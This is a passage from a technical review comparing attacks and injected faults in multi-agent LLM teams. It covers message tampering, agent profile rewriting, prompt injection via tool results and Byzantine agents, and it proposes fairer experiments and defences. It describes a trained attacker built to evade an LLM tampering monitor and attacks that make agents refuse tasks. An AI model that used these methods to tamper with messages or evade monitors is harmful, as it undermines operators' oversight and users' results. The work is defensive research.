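| Exam questions | 36.3% | 80.7% |

Searching for effective attacks during training more than doubled the attacker's success rate, with no change in its access to messages. But some of the gain may come from easier goals, because the attacker sets its own goal and an attack counts as successful if that goal appears in the final output. Familiarity with the problems may also have helped, since the training and test tasks came from the same benchmarks.

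Yan and colleagues compared the trained attacker with four older attacks on the same teams. Debate-Attack adds a malicious agent that spreads false information in a discussion. AutoInject rewrites an agent's output. The other two are the versions of Agent-in-the-Middle. The table shows each attack's success rate, averaged over six sets of tasks.

| Attack | Flat | Chain | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
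| AutoInject | 25.5% | 30.5% | 23.4% |
| Debate-Attack | 38.8% | 45.9% | 31.5% |
| Agent-in-the-Middle, specific change | 66.6% | 74.5% | 60.5% |
| Agent-in-the-Middle, refusal | 69.3% | 73.1% | 65.9% |
| Stealthy tampering, trained | 80.3% | 83.0% | 85.3% |

All four older attacks did worst against hierarchical teams, which also lost the least in the original AutoInject experiments, but the trained attacker did best against these teams. The differences between its three averages are small, but they suggest that a topology that withstands random errors or a fixed attack is not necessarily safer against an attacker that adapts.

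The trained attacker was also harder to detect than Agent-in-the-Middle. A language model checked all messages for signs of tampering, and the results were used to compute a stealth score, where higher means harder to detect. The trained attacker scored between 67.5 and 82.6. The refusal version of Agent-in-the-Middle scored between 12.1 and 31.9, which makes sense because it openly presses an agent to stop working.

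### Is the channel the easier target?

Yan and colleagues call communication the "most promising attack surface". They argue that safety training and new defences make attacks on agents less effective and easier to notice, while messages between agents often lack authentication.

Their experiment does not settle the matter. Of the four older attacks, only Debate-Attack uses a malicious agent; AutoInject and Agent-in-the-Middle also alter messages. None of the four rewrites an agent's instructions, as AutoTransform does. The trained attacker also benefited from a search that the others lacked. A fair test of the argument would put the same effort into training an attacker to rewrite agents' instructions.

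The argument also depends on what an attacker can reach.

| Attack | What the attacker must be able to alter |
|---|---|
| AutoTransform | One agent's profile, once before the run |
| AutoInject | One agent's outgoing messages |
| Agent-in-the-Middle | The messages sent to one agent |
| Stealthy tampering | Messages on some of the links, over several rounds |

Yan and colleagues note that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly run in "native code environments", where agents pass messages through function calls or between processes on the same system. An attacker who can alter those calls can probably also edit the agents' instructions, which takes less work than intercepting messages every round. The channel becomes a separate target when the agents run on different machines and communicate over a network. The operator can still encrypt and sign the messages, and Yan and colleagues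 recommend signing them. Their argument is therefore strongest for agents that communicate over a network without these protections.

Doubts about whether attacks are realistic extend to the wider field. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security and rated each on four qualities. Real-world applicability had the lowest average, 2.9 out of 5, and clarity of the assumptions about the attacker had the highest, 4.1.

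An attacker may be able to target a system through the content its agents process, such as a document or a database record, without access to the agents or their links. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tests this with prompt injection, in which such content contains instructions that an agent mistakes for legitimate ones. The team tested had six agents, which analysed financial documents. An attempt succeeded if it made an agent do something outside its permitted role.

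| Route | Success rate |
|---|---|
| User's request | 19% |
| Tool results | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 31% |
| Manipulation of the coordinating agent | 28% |

On these figures, tool results are a weaker point than messages. But the rates don't all have the same starting point. Some of the attacks between agents begin with an agent that the attacker has already compromised. If the attacker first had to compromise that agent through a tool result, and the two steps were independent, the whole attack would succeed less often:

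0.43 × 0.31 ≈ 13%

The rates are also closer to a worst case than an average, because Paul and Nandy revised attempts that failed in early rounds and, for each type of attack, reported only the highest success rate among the three models they tested.

Adding signatures and a record of each message's origin reduced the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. A signature can show that nobody altered a message on the way, but a compromised agent can sign its own harmful message. So it is unclear why the measure worked so well against attacks that start from a compromised agent, unless the record of origin exposed them.

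### Comparing several targets in one system

Two further studies test attacks on different parts of a team. *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on perception, communication and reasoning. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence against several attacks, including Agent-in-the-Middle, AutoTransform and AutoInject. Within each study, the attacks are tested on the same system and tasks, but other conditions differ.

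| Study | Same agent attacked | Same goal | Same effort | Same metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | No, the trained attacker chooses | No, the trained attacker sets its own | No, only one attacker is trained | Yes, the attack's goal appears in the output |
| Paul and Nandy | No | Broadly, an action outside the agent's role | Partly, 50 attempts per type with revisions | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues (layered attacks) | No, some attacks affect several agents | Mostly, a wrong answer | Not matched | Yes |
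| He and colleagues (trust management) | Unclear | No, refusals or hidden errors | Not matched | No, refusal rate or error rate |

The layered study has the most useful metric. Its team of a coordinator and six specialists answers questions about images. The researchers count an attack as successful only on questions that the team answered correctly without the attack. This is close to the clean-conditional loss, except that the averages for each layer exclude failures they attribute to the model's own hallucinations. Over 15 combinations of model and reasoning method, the average success rate is 44% for the perception layer, 46% for communication and 53% for reasoning.

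This is only weak evidence against the idea that the channel is the best target, because the study mainly compares ways of attacking agents and tests few attacks on messages between healthy ones. The four attacks in its communication layer add or replace agents, put false entries in agents' memories, insert a misleading statement into several agents' system prompts, and make agents wait for each other. The researchers say they can also carry out the last of these through prompts. The reasoning layer includes an attack that changes an agent's role in its system prompt, so two similar changes to agents' instructions count towards different layers.

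The paper also exaggerates the effect of making agents wait for each other. According to the text, this attack's success rate of 71.8% was about 28 and 15 points higher than those of two other communication attacks. In the paper's table, the differences are only about 16 and 9 points.

### Refusals and wrong answers

The trust-management study compares attacks on agents and attacks on messages most directly, because it runs AutoTransform, AutoInject and Agent-in-the-Middle on the same teams of Llama 3.1-8B agents. The table shows results without the defence, averaged over four sets of tasks. In the complete topology, every agent can send messages to every other agent.

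| Topology | Errors, clean | Errors, AutoTransform | Errors, AutoInject | Refusals, Agent-in-the-Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 39.9% | 67.2% | 62.2% | 90.0% |
| Complete | 36.1% | 62.1% | 62.8% | 87.7% |
| Tree | 37.9% | 55.6% | 58.0% | 84.8% |

The paper calls the figures in the last three columns "attack success rates", but they measure different things. The error rates include tasks that the teams would have got wrong without an attack, so an attack with no effect would still score about 38%. He and colleagues warn that the Agent-in-the-Middle figures are not directly comparable with the clean error rate.

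A team that refuses a task has not solved it, so the error rate under Agent-in-the-Middle must be at least as high as the refusal rate. This makes Agent-in-the-Middle the most damaging of the three attacks here. But its goal was also easier, because it only had to stop the team from answering, while AutoTransform and AutoInject introduce errors that other agents might notice and correct. A fairer test would also use the attack on an agent's profile to try to make the agent refuse.

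Comparing AutoTransform with AutoInject is more informative because both try to cause errors and the study scores them the same way. Averaged over all topologies and tasks, AutoTransform raised the error rate by 23.7 points and AutoInject by 23.1. AutoTransform did more damage in chains, and AutoInject did slightly more in the other two topologies.

The researchers also ran complete teams on GPT-4o. AutoTransform raised the error rate by 23.0 points on physics questions and 15.8 on mathematics problems, and AutoInject raised it by 26.6 and 21.3. In the original experiments with these tools, AutoTransform did more damage than AutoInject on GPT-4o. The new results cover only one topology and two sets of tasks, but they make it doubtful that stronger models are generally more vulnerable to bad instructions than to rewritten output.

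The same difference in scoring affects the results for the defence, which examines how a model's attention responds to each message and blocks suspicious ones. With complete teams on physics questions, the defence lowered the refusal rate under Agent-in-the-Middle from 94.6% to 23.5%, and the error rate under AutoInject from 74.5% to 49.1%. But the error rate includes mistakes that teams make without an attack. With the defence in place, these occurred on 42.6% of the questions, so AutoInject added only 6.5 points. The defence's advantage against Agent-in-the-Middle may therefore be smaller than it seems.

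A second version of the defence removes an agent from the team if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 tasks look suspicious. He et al. report that it found every malicious agent under every attack, including Agent-in-the-Middle. In that attack, however, the victim is a healthy agent that receives altered messages. Removing it stops the attack, but the team loses a working agent and the attacker keeps control of the link.

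## When a faulty agent and a faulty message look the same

Under some conditions, the other agents cannot tell from what they receive whether a teammate or a link is faulty. A defence can therefore easily remove a healthy agent when someone has altered that agent's incoming messages. Testers rely on the same ambiguity when they simulate a faulty agent by rewriting its output.

### Where a fault enters and what it imitates

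Studies usually name an injected fault after the real problem it imitates rather than after its injection point.

| Injection | What the tester changes | What the study calls it |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTransform | An agent's profile | A faulty agent |
| AutoInject | A finished message, before others read it | A faulty agent |
| Hallucination in MAS-FIRE | A finished output, before others read it | A fault within an agent |
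| Semantic corruption (Zhou and colleagues) | A finished message, before others read it | A communication fault |
| Message Storm in MAS-FIRE | How often a message arrives | A communication fault |

The three middle rows describe nearly the same operation. Huang and colleagues say AutoInject simulates faulty agents, but they also describe it as intercepting messages between agents. Jia and colleagues place their interceptors in middleware, the software between an agent and whatever receives its output. They argue that faults within agents and faults between agents need fundamentally different injection strategies, but they rewrite an agent's reasoning at the point where messages leave the agent.

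If a researcher changes "30 seats" to "50 seats" in a worker agent's report, the result could appear in one paper as evidence about faulty agents and in another as evidence about faulty communication. Neither label is wrong, but a reader who compares the two papers may mistake a difference in teams, tasks or scoring for a difference between kinds of fault.

### Why a receiver cannot tell at first

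Suppose the worker in the meeting-room team is faulty and reports that the Garden Room has 50 seats. In a second run the worker is healthy and reports 30 seats, but an interceptor changes the number to 50. The verifier cannot tell these runs apart because it receives a report of 50 seats in both.

1. The verifier's response depends on its instructions, its memory and the message it receives, apart from the random choices the model makes as it writes. In symbols, the response follows a distribution P(response | instructions, memory, message).
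2. The verifier has the same instructions and memory in both runs, because the fault has not reached it yet.
3. It receives the same text in both runs, under the worker's name and at the same moment.
4. Every possible response therefore has the same probability in both runs.
5. If all other receivers get the same altered text, they cannot find the fault by comparing what they received.

The argument holds only until the worker does something else that the team can observe. It also requires the faulty agent's text to be identical to the faulty message, which is rare with AutoTransform and AutoInject.

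*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies how processors can agree when some of them behave arbitrarily. In its algorithms with unsigned messages, the failure of a line between two processors is "indistinguishable" from the failure of one of the processors. Several failed lines attached to one processor count as a single processor failure. An algorithm that tolerates two faults therefore tolerates two faulty processors, two faulty lines or one of each.

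*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar evidence from debates in which one of three agents was misinformed. When an uninformed agent disagreed with another agent, it adopted the other's answer no more often if that agent was misinformed than if it was uninformed. The misinformed agent still drew more switches to its answer, between 0.17 and 0.53 per debate compared with 0.03 to 0.15 for an uninformed peer, because it disagreed more often and because of where it spoke in the debate. The messages were not identical, so this is not a strict test of the argument, but the other agents seem to have responded to what the misinformed agent wrote rather than to its hidden state.

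### The sender's memory and its answers

The simplest way to tell the two cases apart is to ask the worker. Suppose the verifier writes back, "Does the Garden Room really have 50 seats?" A worker without a fault still has the database's answer in its memory and replies that the room has 30. A worker with a false rule in its instructions, such as one that counts standing places as seats, will probably repeat that the room has 50.

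This only works if the reply arrives unaltered. If the interceptor also corrupts the reply, as AutoInject does by default, the verifier reads "50 seats" again and learns nothing new. The worker, however, has received a question about a number it never wrote, and could report the discrepancy if it had another way to reach the team.

A faulty worker may also give the right answer, as some GPT-3.5 agents under AutoTransform did when teammates asked for a correction. So a correct reply is evidence of a faulty link, but not proof.

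An agent is also likely to be worse at catching an error in its own memory than in a message. Woo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that kept a false claim byte-for-byte identical and changed only its role in the conversation. On mathematics and logic tasks, models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it did not appear as their own thought. This suggests that if an interceptor alters a message but leaves the sender's memory intact, the sender could still spot the error if it saw the altered text.

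### Actions, delays and losses

Agents also act through tools, and correcting a message does not undo an action. Suppose the worker places a provisional hold on the room it recommends. A faulty worker holds the Garden Room and recommends it. A healthy worker holds the Long Room, and an interceptor then changes its report to recommend the Garden Room. Both reports read the same, but a verifier with access to the booking database would find that the hold and the report disagree only in the second case.

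This kind of mismatch does not always mean that the link is at fault. A faulty worker could have the right room in its memory and still misreport it. If a tester has rewritten a healthy worker's request to the database, as in MAS-FIRE, the worker's memory and the database disagree before the worker sends any report.

When a message is late or missing, the receiver has no text to examine. Lamport and colleagues point out that a processor can detect a missing message only with a timeout, which requires a known maximum delay and clocks that roughly agree. Their algorithm treats a message that misses the limit as the sender's fault because they assume that the communication lines work. Without this assumption, the verifier cannot tell from a timeout whether the worker crashed or its report was lost.

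When the link is slow, the worker has already finished its search, so it can resend the report. It may also start its next task as if the report had arrived, while a slow worker would still be busy with the first one. Output rewriting cannot imitate a crashed worker, because a crashed worker produces no output to rewrite.

### Different messages to different receivers

So far, every receiver has read the same false count. Suppose instead that the worker's message to the decider reads "50 seats", but the verifier tells the decider that it received "30 seats" from the worker. The worker may have told them different things, the verifier may be misreporting what it received, or one of the links may have changed a number. The decider cannot tell which of these happened from the two messages alone.

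*The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, made this case famous. In its example, a commander orders one lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant claims that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is the traitor, because he sees the same thing in both cases. The paper shows that loyal generals using unsigned messages can be sure of reaching agreement only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so m traitors require at least 3m + 1 generals. According to a note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, people had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

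Signatures help distinguish a faulty agent from a faulty link, because a receiver can discard any message that a link has altered. If the verifier and decider hold two different reports with valid signatures from the worker, the worker must have signed both. A fault-injection tool that rewrites the report before the worker's program signs it imitates a faulty worker, and one that rewrites it afterwards imitates a faulty link.

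How the worker sends its reports also helps distinguish the two faults. If its program writes one text and copies it to everyone, conflicting copies suggest that the links are faulty. If it writes to each teammate separately, as in the direct messaging that all six of Huang and colleagues' teams used, the conflict could come from the worker or the links. A tester who wants to imitate an ordinary faulty agent should therefore rewrite a report once and send the same version to everyone. If a language model rewrites each copy separately, the copies may contradict each other, which is a different and perhaps more noticeable fault.

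### What studies of Byzantine agents tested

Researchers have since applied the Byzantine label to teams of language-model agents, but their studies mostly test milder faults. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) connected seven agents in different topologies and made up to six of them Byzantine. The Byzantine agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 in a team whose normal agents ran on GPT-4o mini. The extended version, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), lists ordinary prompts that ask for step-by-step solutions, with no instruction to mislead anyone. Its "attack strategies" are the Byzantine agents' positions in the network, such as the centre of a star. Neither version describes agents that send conflicting messages.

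Zheng and colleagues report that language-model agents often exceed the classical limit, under which seven agents could tolerate only two Byzantine ones. With six Byzantine agents in a fully connected network, the team's consensus was right on nine of ten arithmetic problems. However, on average 62.86% of the seven agents had the right answer before they exchanged any messages, which is 4.4 agents. At most one of those was the normal agent:

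(4.4 − 1) / 6 ≈ 57%

So the supposedly malicious agents were right more than half the time. The classical limit applies to guarantees that hold for any faulty behaviour, so a good average on ten problems with agents that make unintentional mistakes doesn't contradict it.

A proposed defence gives more weight to agents with higher confidence. One version asks each agent for a confidence score, and another estimates the score from the model's internal activity. The second version worked better, but a faulty link would probably defeat it. If an interceptor changed the worker's answer after the estimate, the false answer would keep the original's confidence score.

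Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the version that relies on reported confidence. Their adversarial agents replayed a weak model's answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. On problems from a mathematics tournament, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol started with every answer right. Their accuracy fell to 10% after they exchanged messages with three adversarial agents. Accuracy was 93% under the researchers' own method, in which each agent scores the answers it receives, ignores the sender's claimed confidence, and discards up to three of the lowest-scoring answers.

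A link that replaced an agent's answer and wrote 1.0 in the confidence field would have had the same effect as these adversarial agents. The receivers' own scoring works against both faults because receivers can judge the text without knowing whether the agent or the link introduced the error.

Lee and colleagues include "sending inconsistent information to different neighbors" in their definition of an adversarial agent, but they tested only the behaviour above. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), agents try to settle on a number, and they often failed to reach valid agreement even without Byzantine agents. Each agent broadcasts its proposal to all the others, which seems to rule out conflicting proposals within a round. These studies therefore leave largely untested how a team copes with a member that gives its teammates different versions of the facts.

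### What a shared log adds

Suppose the worker's program also writes each report to a log before sending it. An engineer who has the worker's original output, the log and the verifier's copy can narrow down where the number of seats changed.

| Worker's original output | Shared log | Verifier's copy | Where the number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seats | 30 seats | 50 seats | On the way to the verifier |
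| 30 seats | 50 seats | 50 seats | Between the worker's model and the log |
| 50 seats | 50 seats | 50 seats | Before or while the worker wrote its report |

The log alone is not enough to tell the last two rows apart. If an agent's output is rewritten before it is logged, the agent looks faulty to anyone who doesn't have the original output. The last row also includes a healthy worker that received a false count from the database.

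The agents themselves benefit if they can read the log. In the first row, the verifier could find the right number by comparing its copy with the log. If all agents read reports from the log instead of receiving separate copies, the worker can't quietly tell the verifier one thing and the decider another, but a false entry reaches every agent.

The altered message may even reach the worker that sent it. Some programs rebuild an agent's memory from the shared conversation before each model call. If the tester changed the message there, the worker sees "50 seats" under its own name and may defend the number as its own. The tester meant to corrupt a message but has also changed the agent's state, so the tester needs to check which version the sender sees afterwards.

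A log can be faulty or under someone's control. A blockchain can reduce this risk because no single participant can easily rewrite earlier entries. It can protect an entry once the worker has posted it, but the report may already have been false. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) describe teams on open blockchain networks that aim to tolerate Byzantine agents. They point out that when these teams depend on a leader, several faulty leaders in a row can greatly delay agreement.

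### Whether the route changes the response

The equivalence argument assumes that the false report arrives by the same route in both runs. Woo and colleagues' experiments with tool errors show why this assumption matters. In one experiment, they either left the error in the tool's message or moved it into a note in the user's earlier message, and they tested each version with and without a sentence of advice. With the advice included, four of six models chose the correct next action more often when the error was in the note, and no model did significantly worse. The note also replaced the record of the failed call, so this comparison changed more than the error's location.

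A later experiment kept the note's wording fixed and varied its position. When no retry could fix an error, the right response was to stop and tell the user. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 95% of cases when the error stayed in the tool's message, in 2% when the note was in the earlier user message, and in 100% when the same note came in a new user message after the failed call. The effect of position was also very large for Llama-3.1-8B, but for the other models the average difference between the two positions of the note was at most 0.2 points.

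These were single agents with failed tool calls, and they could tell how the text had reached them from its position in the conversation. The results therefore don't show that agents can detect a hidden interceptor, only that a tester may be measuring the effect of position if an altered report arrives as a user message when the original would have been a tool result. The altered report needs the same position, format and sender's name as the original.

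### Separating the sender from the message

AutoTransform changes both the sender's state and the content it delivers, while AutoInject changes only the content. If AutoTransform does more damage, it could be because the agent remained faulty or because it wrote more harmful text. A four-cell experiment could separate these effects by crossing the sender's state with the content the receiver gets. The design below is a proposal, and the success rates are invented.

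| | Clean report delivered | Corrupted report delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy worker | 80% | 55% |
| Faulty worker | 72% | 40% |

The top left cell is a clean run, the top right is a message fault, and the bottom right is a faulty agent whose own report reaches the team. The bottom left cell is unusual because the worker is faulty but the verifier receives the report a healthy worker would have written.

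content effect = 80 − 55 = 25 points

state effect = 80 − 72 = 8 points

interaction = (80 − 40) − (25 + 8) = 7 points

The faulty worker with its own report lowers the team's score by 40 points. The corrupted report alone accounts for 25 of them and the worker's state alone for 8. The remaining 7 appear only when both are present, possibly because only a healthy worker can correct a corrupted report when the verifier questions it.

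Because of the interaction, the size of each effect also depends on whether the other fault is present. The corrupted report causes a drop of 25 points with a healthy worker and 32 with a faulty one (72 − 40). The worker's faulty state causes a drop of 8 points with a clean report and 15 with a corrupted one (55 − 40). A study that compares only AutoTransform with AutoInject has no bottom left cell and usually has different errors in the two cells on the right, so its results are not enough to calculate the interaction or any of these effect sizes.

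Interactions are hard to measure precisely, because the random error of all four cells adds up. With 100 independent runs in each cell, the standard error would be:

√((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.72 × 0.28 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 100) ≈ 9 points

An interaction of 7 points could then easily be chance. Each cell would need about 700 runs for 7 points to be twice the standard error, although using the same tasks in all four cells should reduce that number.

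### Delivering a twin's report

To fill the cells, the tester needs a clean and a corrupted report for the same task. One way to get them is to run a healthy copy and a faulty copy of the worker.

1. Save the state of the team just before the worker starts, and make two copies of the worker. One keeps its original profile and the other gets a faulty one.
2. Give both the same instruction and the same search results. Each works with its own copy of the booking database, so that neither sees the other's holds.
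3. Wait until both have written their reports, and check that the faulty twin's report contains the intended error. If it doesn't, the task has no corrupted report to deliver.
4. For each cell, keep one twin and its database in the team and remove the other.
5. Deliver one of the two saved reports to every receiver under the worker's name, after the same delay in every cell.

The healthy and faulty workers then deliver identical corrupted text in the right-hand cells and identical clean text in the left-hand cells, so any difference between the rows comes from the worker's state or from chance.

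In two of the cells, the verifier reads a report that the worker remaining in the team did not write. This mismatch could itself confuse the worker. Part of the mismatch is only in wording, and the tester can make that part equal across the cells by always delivering a twin's report. In the clean run, for example, the delivered report would come from a second healthy twin. The factual mismatch remains, because the memory of a healthy worker behind a corrupted link differs from what its teammates read.

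### Why later rounds diverge

The match is exact only for the first report. Suppose the faulty worker recommends the Garden Room, but the verifier receives the healthy twin's report on the Long Room. If the verifier then asks whether the Long Room has a projector, the faulty worker still has its Garden Room recommendation in its context, so it may answer about that room or reply that the verifier has made a mistake.

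A tester could let the healthy twin answer this question too, but its answer may no longer match the one in the clean run, because the verifier may have worded the question differently and the real database now contains the faulty worker's hold on the Garden Room. From this point each cell has its own conversation, so "clean content" means the healthy twin's answer to that conversation rather than the same text in every cell.

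The tester therefore has to choose between swapping one report and swapping them all, and the two versions can give very different results for the same team. With one swap, the state effect includes everything the faulty worker writes afterwards, so this version suits a test of how much damage the worker does after a good first report. If all the reports are swapped, so that a healthy twin writes every message, the state effect can come only from the worker's actions, such as its holds, or from changes to shared memory.

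A strict chain provides a check. If the worker sends one report, takes no action that affects anyone else and then has no further part in the task, its state cannot influence the result, so the state effect should be zero, apart from chance. A clear difference would mean that something else had changed between the rows, such as the delay or the format of the report.

### Experiments that come close

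Published experiments have swapped messages, but apparently none has tested the swap both with and without a faulty sender. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) studies agents that exchange internal numerical representations instead of text. The researchers replaced a message with one of about the same length that the same sender had produced for a different example. This split the message's total effect into the effect of receiving a message for another example and the additional effect of the right content. They also replaced the sender's message with one the receiver had generated, to test whether a separate agent was needed. In some settings, most of the benefit did not come from the message's content.

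*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) used a similar swap on QASC, a set of school science questions. Accuracy was 80.8% with the right message, 72.6% with no message and 46.8% with a message about a question that had a different answer. Compared with no message, a wrong message lowered the receiver's accuracy by about 26 points, while the right one raised it by about 8. Adding a third column for a missing report to the four-cell experiment would show whether the same is true of a team that exchanges text.

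## Designing a fair comparison

The four-cell experiment separates a faulty sender from a faulty message by delivering the same report in both cases. In most published comparisons, the faults also differ in how much text they corrupt and which part of the team they affect, and some never take effect. These differences explain several contradictory findings, and a tester can remove most of the differences before the first run.

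### Equal doses

Huang and colleagues found AutoInject more damaging on GPT-3.5 and AutoTransform more damaging on GPT-4o. AutoInject replaced a fifth of the lines in every message, while AutoTransform did not set how many errors an agent made. The comparison therefore did not hold the error rate constant, and the rate under AutoTransform probably changed with the model.

Suppose a faulty agent sends a wrong report to three teammates in each of four rounds. The team receives 12 corrupted deliveries, and its success rate falls by 36 points. In a second hypothetical test, every agent is healthy, but one link corrupts its message in each of the four rounds. The team receives 4 corrupted deliveries, and its success rate falls by 15 points.

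agent fault: 36 / 12 = 3.0 points per delivery

link fault: 15 / 4 = 3.75 points per delivery

The agent fault does more harm in total, but the link fault does more harm per corrupted delivery. Neither figure shows which would do more harm with the same number of corrupted deliveries, because dividing total harm by the number of deliveries assumes that each one does the same amount. If the first false report convinces the decider, the next three add nothing. If healthy agents can outvote one misinformed teammate but not two, the second false report does more harm than the first.

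In the AutoInject experiments, when a fifth of the lines in each affected message were corrupted, tripling the share of affected messages from 0.2 to 0.6 roughly quadrupled the average loss, from 4.2 to 17.2 points. When every message was affected, tripling the share of corrupted lines from 0.2 to 0.6 increased the loss by a factor of only about 1.6, from 25.6 to 42.0 points.

It is better to give both faults the same dose. In the invented example, the tester could corrupt all three links of a healthy agent, which makes 12 deliveries. The tester could also let the faulty agent's reports reach only one teammate and give the other two a healthy twin's reports, which makes 4. The results might look like this:

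| Corrupted deliveries | Points lost, faulty links | Points lost, faulty agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 12 | 31 | 36 |

The agent fault now does slightly more damage than the message fault at either dose, although it did less per delivery in the first calculation. Dividing damage by deliveries was misleading because damage levels off as the dose grows.

Topology also affects how many deliveries a fault corrupts. In a chain, each agent has one receiver, so a faulty agent and a faulty link corrupt the same number of deliveries. In a team of seven where every agent writes to all the others, a faulty agent corrupts six deliveries per round, while a faulty link corrupts one.

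The number of rounds can also depend on how the run is going. In Camel's programming runs with injected errors, Huang and colleagues found that successful runs took 8.89 rounds on average and failed runs took 11.57. Without injected errors, the averages were 9.31 and 9.79. If the fault corrupts every message from an agent, failing runs receive a higher dose partly because they are failing. A tester who plots damage against the number of corrupted messages could then mistake a result of failure for its cause. Setting the dose in advance, for example by corrupting only the worker's first two reports, largely avoids this.

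### Faults that do not take

Studies differ in how they handle faults that never take effect. Jia and colleagues report that 99% of their injections succeeded. They reran the failed ones and excluded a few tasks from the tool-fault tests because the agents never called a tool. Zhou and colleagues excluded the 318 runs in which the fault did not take effect. This choice matters little, since counting all 318 as successes or all as failures would change the overall failure rate from 80.2% to 78.6% or 80.6%.

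A fault in an agent's instructions can reach its injection point and still produce no error. Suppose an altered profile makes the worker err in 60% of runs and lowers the team's success rate by 12 points on average. If the profile does harm only through those errors, the loss per erring run is:

12 / 0.60 = 20 points

Medical researchers make the same correction in trials where some patients never take the drug. The condition is strict, because a new profile can also make the worker's reports longer, vaguer or slower, even in runs without the intended error. A tester can estimate such side effects with a sham profile, which has the same length and style but adds a harmless instruction, such as to mention which floor the room is on. If the sham profile costs 3 points, and the faulty profile has the same side effects in every run, the estimate becomes:

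(12 − 3) / 0.60 = 15 points

Each run in which the worker errs needs a clean run of the same task for comparison. Using the average clean run instead can mislead, because the worker may err mostly on requests with many conditions, which the team often fails even without an error.

The correction also becomes unreliable when few runs contain an error. If the worker errs in 5% of runs, dividing by 0.05 turns an uncertainty of 2 points in the average loss into one of 40 points. This would be a problem for AutoTransform on GPT-3.5, which produced far fewer errors than the researchers requested. In such cases, rewriting the profile until it produces the requested error rate is better than correcting the result afterwards.

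### What the fault changes

Jia and colleagues found communication faults mild, while Zhou and colleagues found them severe. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies tested different faults. In MAS-FIRE, messages arrived too often or went to the wrong agents, but the agents still received the text they needed. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, that text was missing, late, outdated or wrong.

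Both studies tested duplicated messages, and their results are consistent, because duplicates did serious harm only when no software filtered them out. MAS-FIRE also includes a fault that removes needed information, which made Camel fail about a third of its tasks. Jia and colleagues class this as a planning fault within an agent, so a reader who looks only at communication faults would miss the result.

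Differences in content also confound comparisons between a faulty agent and a faulty message. Huang and colleagues had Camel write a game of Snake. With a faulty agent made by AutoTransform, the game started, but the snake moved at an uncontrollable speed and the left arrow key could move it up. With AutoInject, which corrupts messages, a missing start-up command and a wrong window size stopped the game from running at all. The researchers conclude that corrupting messages does more damage than changing an agent's profile. But a faulty agent that left out the same command would have broken the game just as badly, so the example compares two kinds of programming error. A fair comparison would deliver the same wrong text in both cases.

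### Message paths behind the labels

"Hierarchical" teams rank first in Huang and colleagues' experiments and last in Zhou and colleagues'. The label covers different teams.

The table shows how the affected information reaches the agent that makes the final decision. For Zhou and colleagues, the table covers faults in the worker's report.

| Study and label | Example | Path to the final agent | Does an unaffected version arrive? |
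|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, linear | Self-collaboration | Faulty coder → tester | No |
| Huang, flat | Camel | Faulty assistant ↔ user | No |
| Huang, hierarchical | MAD | Faulty debater → judge ← healthy debater | Yes |
| Zhou, sequential | | Worker → verifier → decider | No |
| Zhou, hierarchical | | Worker → supervisor | No |
| Zhou, flat | | Worker → verifier → decider, and worker → decider | Yes |

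In both studies, the label with the best result belongs to a team whose final agent receives a version of the work that the fault has not affected. AgentVerse also fits this explanation. It is a hierarchical team, but it depends on one solver, and it lost as many points in programming as a linear team.

The explanation does not account for a slight difference in Huang and colleagues' small test of four-agent teams. Healthy answers reached the other agents with or without a leader, but performance fell slightly less in the team with a leader. The difference was only a few questions, so a leader may help a little or not at all.

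Two changes would test the explanation directly. If it is right, giving Zhou and colleagues' supervisor a second worker should make the hierarchical team much more robust, and removing MAD's fault-free debater should make MAD much less robust. Labels for team structure are unreliable even for the same software. Jia and colleagues describe MetaGPT as having a hierarchical organisation and a linear pipeline, while Huang and colleagues class it as linear. A study should list every path from the injection point to the final decision, and compare agent and message faults on the same set of paths.

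### Position and timing

Published results disagree about whether early faults are worse than late ones. Huang and colleagues identified the planner, which acts early, as the weak point, and so did the *PEAR* benchmark. But in Zhou and colleagues' sequential teams, losing an early request on the Admin tasks did much less damage than losing the final report.

The effect of a fault depends on whether the team can replace the affected information. The Admin worker could make up for a lost request, but the agents that act after a faulty planner may have no better plan to follow. An average over positions would hide this difference, so results for each position belong in separate rows.

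To compare an agent fault with a message fault, the tester should make both first reach the rest of the team at the same delivery, such as the worker's first report to the verifier. The faulty profile has to act earlier, because it must influence the worker's search or writing, but no other agent sees its effect until the report arrives.

Faults are better timed by events in the run than by the clock, because thirty seconds after the start, one worker may still be searching while another has finished. A faulty worker may also take longer to write its report, so the tester should hold the reports in runs with and without the fault until the same point.

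### One bad message or a lasting fault

AgentChaos reports that a system's architecture determines how robust it is, but also that persistent faults override architectural advantages. In Zhou and colleagues' test of repeated corruption, the flat team failed only when the fault reached every path. This suggests that the two findings, which seem to conflict, can both be true, because architecture helps as long as the fault leaves some path intact.

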